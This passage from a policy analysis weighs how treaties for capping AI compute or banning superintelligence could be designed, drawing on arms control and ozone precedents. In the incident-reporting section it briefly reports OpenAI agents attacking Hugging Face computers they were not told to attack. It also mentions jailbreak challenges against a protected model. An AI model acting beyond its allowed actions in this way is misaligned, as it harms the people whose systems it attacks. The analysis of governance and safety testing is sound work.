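The 2023 draft is stricter about existing models. It would outlaw even the use of systems above the limit, including many that companies were already selling by 2025. It would also ban human-level AI by name. But its enforcement is closer to a staged commitment, because states would accept the cap first and negotiate an inspectorate later. The Biological Weapons Convention followed the same order and still has no inspectors. Miotti's treaty text does say how the cap could end. The future agency could lift it on "compelling evidence" that the agency could build such systems safely.

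### Objections and the authors' replies

One objection is that better algorithms would make a fixed compute cap steadily less protective. Scher and colleagues agree, which is why they combine the cap with research limits and let officials lower it. They also warn that a sudden discovery, or a kind of AI that needs far less computing, could defeat the plan with little notice. Their limits do not cover improvements in how people use a finished model, such as better prompts. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models (inference) would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. If a model could do substantial AI research by itself, inspectors would have to control inference too, which is much harder to monitor. In the conference proceedings version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and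 colleagues still call the plan technically sufficient "if implemented today", as they had eight months earlier, but that claim becomes harder to defend as models improve.

Research bans are also difficult to verify, because research doesn't require a factory. The paper argues that few people have the necessary skills, most of them want to obey the law, and someone in a secret project might report it. It concedes that a small group using ordinary computers could escape notice. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that an informant can expose a secret project, but perhaps only after many years. The research limits would probably do more to slow open work at companies and universities, where publication and hiring are easy to see, than to stop a determined government.

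The threat of force could also cause the conflict the agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI answers that governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, and that the draft gives them alternatives such as inspections, sanctions and dispute procedures. Setting out the conditions for an attack could also deter violations and make abuse harder. This reply is somewhat persuasive if governments already believe that superintelligence would kill everyone. Otherwise, the article would give a powerful state a new justification for attacking a rival on the basis of its own intelligence. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist. Evidence about an AI project could be at least as ambiguous, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

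Another concern is that monitoring chips and researchers would give governments new means of repression. The paper accepts this risk but argues that uncontrolled development is worse, because whoever first built an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. It suggests narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards. However, the draft agreement gives two governments most of that oversight and gives other countries' citizens little protection from either.

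MIRI acknowledges that the political will for an agreement does not exist, but argues that it can appear suddenly, for example after a crisis or near miss, and that governments will then need a text ready. MIRI also describes a staged route, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs, and only later negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles a small part of this, but President Trump's opposition to international regulation makes the later steps unlikely for now.

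A slow approach also conflicts with the authors' own warning that delay will spread chips more widely and make dangerous models harder to control. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advises against starting with smaller steps for this reason, calling the situation "already clearly out-of-hand". The later draft starts with smaller steps despite this risk because governments might at least take those now.

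## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the treaties that have a track record. It leaves out the agreements and drafts on AI, which are too new to have one.

| Treaty | What it restricts | Exceptions | Exit terms | Verification | Who stayed outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 1925 | Use in war | Retaliation, non-parties | No exit clause | None until 1987 | Japan until 1970, US until 1975 | Italy and Iraq broke it; now customary law |
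| Biological weapons, 1972 | Making and keeping | None in war | Three months | None | Israel | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Making, keeping and use | None in war | 90 days | Inspectors | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | All declared stocks gone by 2023; Syria cheated |
| Warships, 1922–36 | Size and tonnage | War; from 1930, rivals' building | Washington: two years, ending it for all | Exchange of data | Japan after 1936 | No battleship race for 14 years, then collapse |
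| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Tests in air, space and water | Underground tests | Three months | Remote detection | France, China | Testing moved underground |
| Nuclear tests, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | None | Six months | Sensors; inspections once in force | Nine of 44 required states | Not in force; only North Korea has declared tests since 1998 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | Five states keep theirs | Three months | Inspectors | India, Israel, Pakistan | Four more nuclear-armed states |
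| Nuclear ban, 2017 | All nuclear weapons | None | 12 months, longer in war | Inspectors not yet chosen | All nine nuclear-armed states | No warheads given up |
| Landmines, 1997 | All anti-personnel mines | A few for training | Six months, longer in war | Annual reports | US, Russia, China, India | 55 million mines destroyed; five states left |
| Ozone, 1987 | Making and consuming listed chemicals | Approved uses, later dates for poorer states | One year, after four years | Reports and air measurements | Nobody | About 99 per cent phased out |

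### Did weak beginnings lead to strong rules?

Five of these restrictions began as narrow or partial rules. States banned the use of gas 68 years before they banned its possession. They agreed to halve CFCs, then agreed three years later to phase them out. The test bans tightened in stages, but the last treaty has never entered into force. The naval powers extended their caps to more kinds of ship in 1930 and had abandoned them by the end of 1939. The 1980 rules on landmines led to a total ban, but only among states that were willing to negotiate outside the original forum.

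Treaties that started weak have therefore had almost every possible result. Of the five cases, only the ozone treaty had a procedure that let a majority tighten existing limits for everyone. In the others, each step needed fresh consent from the states that stood to lose most from it. Methyl bromide was still phased out slowly under the ozone treaty, but without the majority procedure, a few reluctant governments could probably have delayed the CFC phase-out too.

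Strong beginnings can also leave something unfinished, as the Biological Weapons Convention did with inspections.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested that a treaty could also start with few members instead of weak rules. In their model, members decide together how much to demand of each other, so reluctant members lower the demands. If the keenest states write the rules and admit others later, the agreement can end up more demanding than one that included everyone from the start.

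The mine ban and the 2017 nuclear ban both started small, and both have stricter rules than the consensus forums produced. The mine ban grew from 122 signatories to 166 parties, but the armies with the most mines still have not joined after more than 25 years. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Starting small works best when members gain from cooperating among themselves, and less well when the main danger comes from the states that stay out.

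### Military value, substitutes and producers

Low military value is the best predictor of which weapons states ban completely. States banned biological weapons first and chemical weapons two decades later, and no nuclear-armed state has accepted a ban on nuclear weapons. The mine ban is a clearer test, because the weapon and the treaty stayed the same while some members' view of the threat changed. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours decided they needed mines again and withdrew from the treaty.

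A weapon's military value is a better guide to whether states will ban it than to whether they will cap it. Battleships were among the most prized weapons in 1922, yet five navies agreed to limit them. The cap let each navy keep a fleet and save money while its rivals did the same.

A limit is easier to accept when there are substitutes for what it restricts. Manufacturers had replacements for CFCs, and armies that gave up anti-personnel mines kept anti-vehicle ones. But a substitute can defeat the purpose of a limit if it does the same harm. Navies that could not build more battleships spent the money on cruisers and aircraft carriers, which also threatened their rivals.

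The number of producers explains less, since both CFCs and capital ships had few. Having few producers makes a limit easier to administer but does not make governments want one.

### Why states refuse inspections

Ease of detection seems to matter a great deal, but rivals often fail to agree on inspections, even though a state with nothing to hide could let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this happens because inspectors learn too much. In their mathematical model, one state might secretly arm, and another might respond by arming or attacking. A deal must expose enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage and prefers to exploit it. If no degree of openness meets both conditions, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

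The model predicts that states will limit weapons they can monitor from outside, and will accept inspectors only where inspections reveal few other secrets. Coe and Vaynman tested this prediction on three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

- **Between the world wars**, the powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The British Admiralty thought that counting ships and measuring guns required no inspections. Aircraft were harder, because civilian factories could switch to bombers. Britain also opposed inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had dwindled.
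- **During the Cold War**, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Mobile missiles were harder to watch. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.
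- **In Iraq**, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections after 1991 mainly at his palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so these visits threatened his life. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

This is the most persuasive of the explanations because it also accounts for agreements that states failed to make. But the evidence for it is limited, since Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves and had few internal Soviet records. Officials may also cite secrecy to block a deal they dislike for other reasons, as weapons laboratories did with inspections in the nuclear test talks. The claim that a more secure Saddam would have opened up and avoided the 2003 war is plausible but impossible to test.

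The model implies that a total ban, though simpler to state than a cap, may be harder to verify. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because ten hidden weapons change little between states that have a hundred each but could be decisive against a state that has none. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided this problem only because most governments thought that a state would gain little by cheating.

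*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) extends the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses, where states want to restrain military competition without giving up the civilian benefits. Vaynman's latest book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. The 1987 missile treaty fits this argument because it followed a change of Soviet leadership, but leaders also change without a treaty following.

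### Do states ban only what they can spare?

A treaty's good compliance record may reflect how little it required of its members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), defining the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. If most treaties are shallow, high compliance is unsurprising, and negotiators can learn little from it about how to enforce a deep one.

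The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states are ever willing to limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". States may also agree to a limit because it hurts a rival more than it hurts them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration sought advantage as well as stability and disarmament when it negotiated the treaty on missile defences.

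States sometimes give up weapons they could still use. The United States and Russia gave up their declared chemical arsenals, and the naval powers scrapped usable battleships. In both cases, their main rivals gave up the same weapons. Whether a state can do without a weapon depends partly on whether others keep it, and a treaty can change that. Governments seem less willing to give up weapons they see as their last protection against invasion.

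Selection also distorts comparisons between members and outsiders. States that expected to need landmines mostly stayed out of the ban, so members would probably have used fewer mines than outsiders even without it. Following one state over time is more informative. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined, and it had no other evident reason to do so. A study that looks only at treaties in force will also miss failed negotiations, including the attempts to restrict gas production in the 1920s and the draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001.

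### How an exception can make a treaty worth joining

An exception weakens a rule, but it can also attract a state that would refuse a rigid one. In an invented example, complying with a treaty is worth 2 units to a state in an ordinary year. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance of an emergency, which reduces that value by 30 units. Staying out is worth 0.

If the treaty has no exceptions, the state gains 2 a year and expects to lose 0.1 × 30 = 3, so membership is worth −1.0 a year and the state stays out. Suppose instead that the treaty lets the state escape the limit in an emergency if it pays 5, perhaps as compensation. In an emergency, the state then forgoes the usual benefit and pays 5 but avoids the loss of 30. Membership is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 a year, so the state joins.

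The state's partner has the same right to escape and is equally likely to use it. If each escape by the partner does harm *L*, the value of membership to the state falls by 0.1 × *L*.

| Harm from the partner's escape (*L*) | Value of membership per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 13 | 0 |
| 50 | −3.7 |

Above 13, the state is better off outside either version of the treaty. Even if the partner's escape did no harm, a price of escaping above 18 would make membership worth less than nothing. If the price is too low, states will escape whenever compliance is inconvenient.

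In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Rosendorff and Milner developed this logic more fully. In their model, countries repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how much political pressure for protection they will face later. An escape clause makes an agreement easier to reach and more durable, as long as the penalty for using it is agreed in advance and is neither too low nor too high. The result is a proof about a simplified world, and it concerns tariffs. An exporter can survive a few years of higher tariffs, and the importing country can later lower them.

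Exceptions help only where the other parties can withstand one party's use of them. A year of extra methyl bromide did little damage to any one country. A larger battleship took years to build, so rivals had time to respond. But a state that used a one-year exception to build nuclear weapons would still have them when the year ended, and no compensation would restore its neighbours' security.

The right to retaliate with gas was a different kind of exception because a state could use it only after an enemy had broken the rule. In theory, it posed no threat to a party that complied. It did harm mainly by justifying stockpiles of gas.

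### What samples of treaties reveal about exit and escape

Most treaties have some way out. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70 per cent of her sample and escape clauses in 19 per cent. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limited duration. *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter of her book, describes the sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, drawn at random from the UN's treaty collection. One team recorded the problems the states faced and another recorded the clauses, so that neither judgement would influence the other. International organisations had a formal role in monitoring 63 per cent of the disarmament agreements, but less than a quarter of other security agreements.

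An earlier study, *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), examined exit terms in a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60 per cent of them had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Notice periods were most often six or twelve months, and tended to be longer where each party would gain by cheating while the others complied.

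Weapons bans fit that description, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons require only about three months' notice of withdrawal. Their drafters probably cared more about being able to leave quickly if a rival cheated than about getting a long warning before a rival left. Most of the agreements in the sample have only two parties, so it is not an ideal guide to such treaties.

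States rarely leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. They were concentrated in 191 treaties, or 3.5 per cent of the total, with an average of about eight each. In some cases, the state was moving to a newer treaty on the same subject. In others, it was trying to gain bargaining power. The United States, for example, left two UN agencies in the 1970s and 1980s and rejoined after putting pressure on their members to change.

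The working paper *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* proposes that one member's exit need not cause alarm, but that several exits close together can hasten an organisation's end. The five withdrawals from the mine ban took effect within two months of each other. The ban has since gained a member and lost no others, but it is too early to tell whether more members will leave.

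Governments have not always used escape clauses as theorists expected. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade invoked its emergency clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The clause was meant to deter abuse by making a state that invoked it compensate the members it harmed or face retaliation, but compensation and retaliation both became rare. Later, the main deterrent was that other members could challenge the claimed emergency before the World Trade Organization. A penalty written into a treaty therefore needs someone willing to enforce it.

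Many human rights treaties have clauses that let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency if they notify the other parties. Helfer describes a study of emergencies from 1976 to 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses and usually disclosed which rights they had suspended and for how long. Governments that faced little scrutiny at home disclosed less and kept rights suspended for years. A second study found that autocracies increased their violations during declared emergencies, while democracies did not. If weapons treaties work similarly, notification rules will mainly restrain governments that already face scrutiny at home. Secrecy would make the problem worse, because courts and voters seldom know what happens inside a weapons programme.

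### Do treaties change what states do?

A large 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. According to the lead author's account in Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years on the work, searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those in other fields generally did not. Enforcement was the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed likely to improve the results.

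The review is a useful warning against judging treaties by their best-known successes, but its average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular weapons ban. Researchers usually estimate a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, or the same states before and after they join. The first comparison fails for the ozone treaty, which every country has joined. It also understates the effect if a treaty changes how non-members behave, for example by leading manufacturers to stop making a chemical for anyone. The effects of arms treaties are especially hard to measure, because the most important may be wars or weapons programmes that never happened.

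The ten treaties in the opening table also cannot settle which explanation is right. Several causes often occur together. The CFC phase-out, for example, had several advantages at once, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. The treaties also influenced one another, as when negotiators copied withdrawal clauses or responded to an earlier failure, so they are not independent trials. Comparisons within a single treaty, such as between CFCs and methyl bromide or between one state before and after a new threat, are better evidence because they hold more of the other conditions constant, but there are few of them.

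## Designing a layered agreement for AI: which limits could be staged, suspended or permanent

An agreement on AI could combine staged and unconditional commitments. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons even in war, sets a ten-year schedule for destroying them, and lets its members add to its lists of chemicals without a new treaty. A layered agreement on AI could likewise apply different rules to incident reports, training, computing power and superintelligence. But even people who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about how much to restrict.

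### Whether to ban, halt or slow AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, but as a domestic law rather than a treaty, it could not itself bind laboratories in China.

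The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could disempower humanity. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defined it more narrowly, as AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary's broader definition might outlaw models already on sale, because it covers AI that only matches people at many tasks.

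Andrea Miotti also calls for prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), although his 2023 draft treaty would have let an agency lift its cap if there were compelling evidence of safety. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute for the stricter view that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI capability. One argument for permanence is that companies with money at stake will push to relax the limits as soon as the rules allow it. But some supporters of the bill may not need it to be permanent. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed it, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

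Others would restrict AI until it meets certain conditions. Finke's plan starts with a compute cap and raises it once the parties agree that the risks are under control, so somebody must show that larger models are safe before anyone may train them. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would let developers exceed a computing threshold under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if audits found the risk unacceptable. Because training continues unless auditors find a problem, the treaty offers less protection than Finke's cap against dangers that they cannot yet detect.

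Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordinated limits on the pace of progress in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. On 30 November he outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

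Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He also argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

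Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), replies that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to approving models one by one because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approval could make dangerous work look safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. The answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

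President Trump opposes international limits. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, his word for AI in general, and "not rein it in". His main argument is economic growth. A broader argument against limits is that they would bind honest governments while a rival trained AI in secret, and would delay real benefits because of a danger nobody can measure. The objection about secret training is most persuasive against limits that inspectors cannot check.

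American law may change before any treaty is agreed. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist their bills. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation before international coordination. Domestic regulation would at least create regulators with the expertise a treaty needs. A treaty would also need a president willing to negotiate it and, normally, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

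### Finke's conditions for relaxing a cap

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a compute cap, that some less capable states remain outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. The parties would raise the cap in steps. He judges the possible conditions for doing so by four criteria, from most to least important:

- accuracy, or how well the condition tracks the real risk, even when interested groups try to manipulate it;
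- preservation of sovereignty, or how far a state can still change course if its own assessment changes;
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell when the condition holds;
- precedent in earlier agreements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
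| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements and are not entirely consistent. For example, the precedent for having no relaxation condition is rated low in the paper's text but medium in its table.

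Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Preparedness includes both AI safety research and society's ability to withstand cyber attacks or sudden job losses, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke suggests that a council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the estimate, or care more about other risks. The council could instead decide whether researchers had solved the problems on a published list, such as proving mathematically that a system will not produce harmful output. Many developers consider such proofs unattainable.

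A condition for relaxing limits could also require a model to resist deliberate attacks. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result could have relaxed its limits too soon.

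Incidents are easier to count. One database recorded 370 in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a period with few incidents under the cap would reveal little about the larger models trained after it was lifted. A global AI project would reduce the pressure to race, but if it needed a particular state's participation, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out.

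### Five years, with exit at four months' notice

Finke recommends applying the cap at once, for five years, and choosing the conditions later. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, subject to the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could leave earlier, on four months' notice, after extraordinary events.

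The weakness of this plan is that the cap would apparently lapse if the parties agreed on nothing, as New START's limits did, so a government that dislikes the cap has a reason to reject every proposed condition. Finke also warns that developers who expect a time limit to expire can prepare for a burst of development. A safer default, like that of the Montreal Protocol's planned CFC cut, would keep the cap in force until the parties agreed how to relax it. However, some governments may accept a five-year cap but refuse an open-ended one.

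Finke derives the notice period from an emergency in which a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months. A party that wants to stay ahead needs to be free of the cap before the centre opens. Its margin is the construction time minus both the time it takes to discover the project and the notice period. The table gives this margin in months, and a negative number means the party is still bound by the cap when the centre opens.

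| Notice period | Built in 4 months, found at once | Built in 4 months, found after 3 | Built in 12 months, found at once | Built in 12 months, found after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | −3 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 months | −2 | −5 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 months | −8 | −11 | 0 | −3 |

Four months is therefore short enough for the fastest construction only if someone discovers the project on its first day. The party would have some extra time, because the outsider would still have to train its model after the centre opened.

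The other parties would want a longer notice period, because a departing state that already had large data centres could start a forbidden training run as soon as its notice ended, and the others would have only four months' warning. MIRI's 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal of the chips. If the departing state could start rebuilding only after it had left, the others would have 16 to 24 months before its new centre opened.

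Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington naval treaty, but that precedent is doubtful because Japan's notice of termination ended the treaty for all five powers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes this promise, but the company had already dropped it in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

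The new condition resembles the naval escalator clause, because a rival's progress removes the restraint. It also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the strongest reason to hurry. The episode suggests that a promise to stop is hard to keep if the company would lose its position while its rivals remained free to continue. It does not show that a treaty would fail, because this was one company's policy, which Anthropic could change without anyone's consent, and a treaty could restrain the competitors too.

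Anthropic has continued to restrain itself in smaller ways. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was unsatisfactory. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It seems less enthusiastic about binding limits. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out that the only federal bill its lobbyists promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models, except where catastrophic harm was imminent.

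### Reporting and incident warnings

The treaty record supports different rules for the four layers of an AI agreement.

| Layer | Could it begin weak? | Could a vote tighten it? | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and warnings | Yes | Yes | Delay of sensitive details |
| Monitored training | Yes | Yes | Faster approval, with inspectors present |
| Compute cap | Only with reductions already scheduled | Yes, if the United States and China agree | Narrow and temporary, if any |
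| Ban on superintelligence | No | Technical thresholds only | None |

Reporting requirements can start weak because even a short list of reportable incidents is useful, and a state gives up little by joining. The incident channel between the United States and China has no published list. The two governments could begin with clear cases, such as an AI system that attacks computers it was not told to attack. OpenAI's agents did this to the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Other states could join later, and members could vote to add new kinds of incident, much as the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to their list.

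States outside the two leading powers could also go first. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to share systems for monitoring incidents. These countries would admit AI companies to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits. The ozone treaty's trade rules put similar pressure on countries outside the treaty. Conditions on market access could influence companies that sell abroad, but they would not reach a secret military laboratory.

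In an emergency, a government may need to delay disclosing which weakness an attacker used, but it could still report at once that a system was out of control. War makes these warnings more important, because a government might mistake an attack by a runaway system for an attack by its enemy. The agreement should therefore state that the duty to warn continues in wartime.

### Monitored training

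Monitoring could begin with evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily. National regulators could then gain the power to block a training run, and foreign inspectors could come later. The first stage has already proved difficult. Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Governments will probably be even more reluctant to admit a rival's inspectors, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman identified. Starting with weak monitoring gives engineers time to develop checks that reveal fewer secrets, but rivals can verify little until those checks exist.

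A waiting period is one rule that a vote could tighten. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the forecast, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays were short because researchers could keep using their previous model, which was only slightly worse. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Limiting how much any model may contribute to AI research would probably delay superintelligence more than lengthening the wait.

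A government might ask to bypass monitoring in an emergency, perhaps to train a model that could defend hospitals or power grids against a cyber attack. The critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide suggest that the government should have to apply for each project and that approval should expire. But the trained model and any copies would remain after the exemption ended. Officials could instead speed up approval and keep the inspectors in place.

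### How quickly a fixed compute cap would weaken

Better training methods would weaken a fixed compute cap. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the drafts of 2023 and 2025, and training became three times more efficient every year, then after *n* years a training run at the cap would achieve as much as a run of 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ FLOP with the original methods. If training became six times more efficient every year, the equivalent would be 6ⁿ × 10²⁴ FLOP.

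| Years under the cap | Gain at 3 times a year | Gain at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 279,936 |

To cancel the gains over Finke's five years, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP at the slower rate, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the faster one. Both are below 10²² FLOP, the threshold under which the 2025 draft doesn't require anyone to report training. If the limits stayed fixed, an unreported run could match the results of one that originally needed the full cap after about 4.2 years at the slower rate, or 2.6 years at the faster one.

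Both rates are assumptions. They may be too high, because researchers often need large training runs to test whether an improvement works, and the cap would forbid these. Limits on research could slow the gains further. If efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would be about 7.6 times higher after five years. But the rates may be too low if AI speeds up the research. The Straits Times reports that the non-profit evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

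A cap that starts weak and needs fresh consent for every reduction would therefore probably fall behind. The parties could instead agree at the start on a schedule of reductions that take effect unless they vote to stop them. Other states are unlikely to get the power to outvote the United States and China, so reductions beyond the schedule would need both governments' consent, but neither government alone could stop a scheduled reduction. Raising the cap would require consensus. The reductions could not continue indefinitely, because the cap would eventually restrict the small models that university students train.

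A party may want an emergency right to exceed the cap if an outsider does so. This right could require evidence and consultation, as the naval clause of 1936 did, but it should also set a maximum in advance and expire after a few months. It would still be riskier than the naval clause, because a developer can copy a trained model and use it to help build a stronger one. Cutting off the outsider's supply of chips would usually be safer than matching its training run.

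### A core ban on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would gain little from starting with weaker limits. States with chemical weapons needed years to destroy their stockpiles, but no government is known to have a superintelligence to dismantle. States accepted a full ban on blinding lasers before their armies depended on them, and they could do the same with superintelligence. A weaker first stage would have to permit some attempts to build it, and one successful attempt might be irreversible.

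Only the measurable signs of an attempt, such as the training limits in the 2025 draft, would need to change over time. Officials could vote to update these numbers without changing the prohibition.

The parties could still lift a permanent ban by consent if researchers found a convincing way to control superintelligence. The ban mainly stops one government from making that decision for everyone. But it could outlast the danger if a single party refused to lift it, which is one reason Finke rates the accuracy of this option as only medium.

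### Should war release a state from the ban?

A wartime exception could let a state build superintelligence if its enemy did so first, much as France's 1926 reservation allowed it to retaliate with gas. The threat to use gas was credible because an army could expect to harm its enemy more than itself. An uncontrollable AI system would also endanger the country that built it. Building a second one in response would leave both populations facing two such systems, so the enemy might not believe the threat. If the enemy thought it could control superintelligence, it might instead see the threat as a reason to finish first.

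An army could also use gas from a stockpile within days, but a state that began training a superintelligence only after its enemy had built one would need months and might lose the war before it finished. To make its threat to retaliate credible, it would have to keep chips, researchers and training methods ready in peacetime, and other parties would do the same. Just as the right to retaliate with gas justified stockpiles, a right to build superintelligence in retaliation would bring every party closer to breakout.

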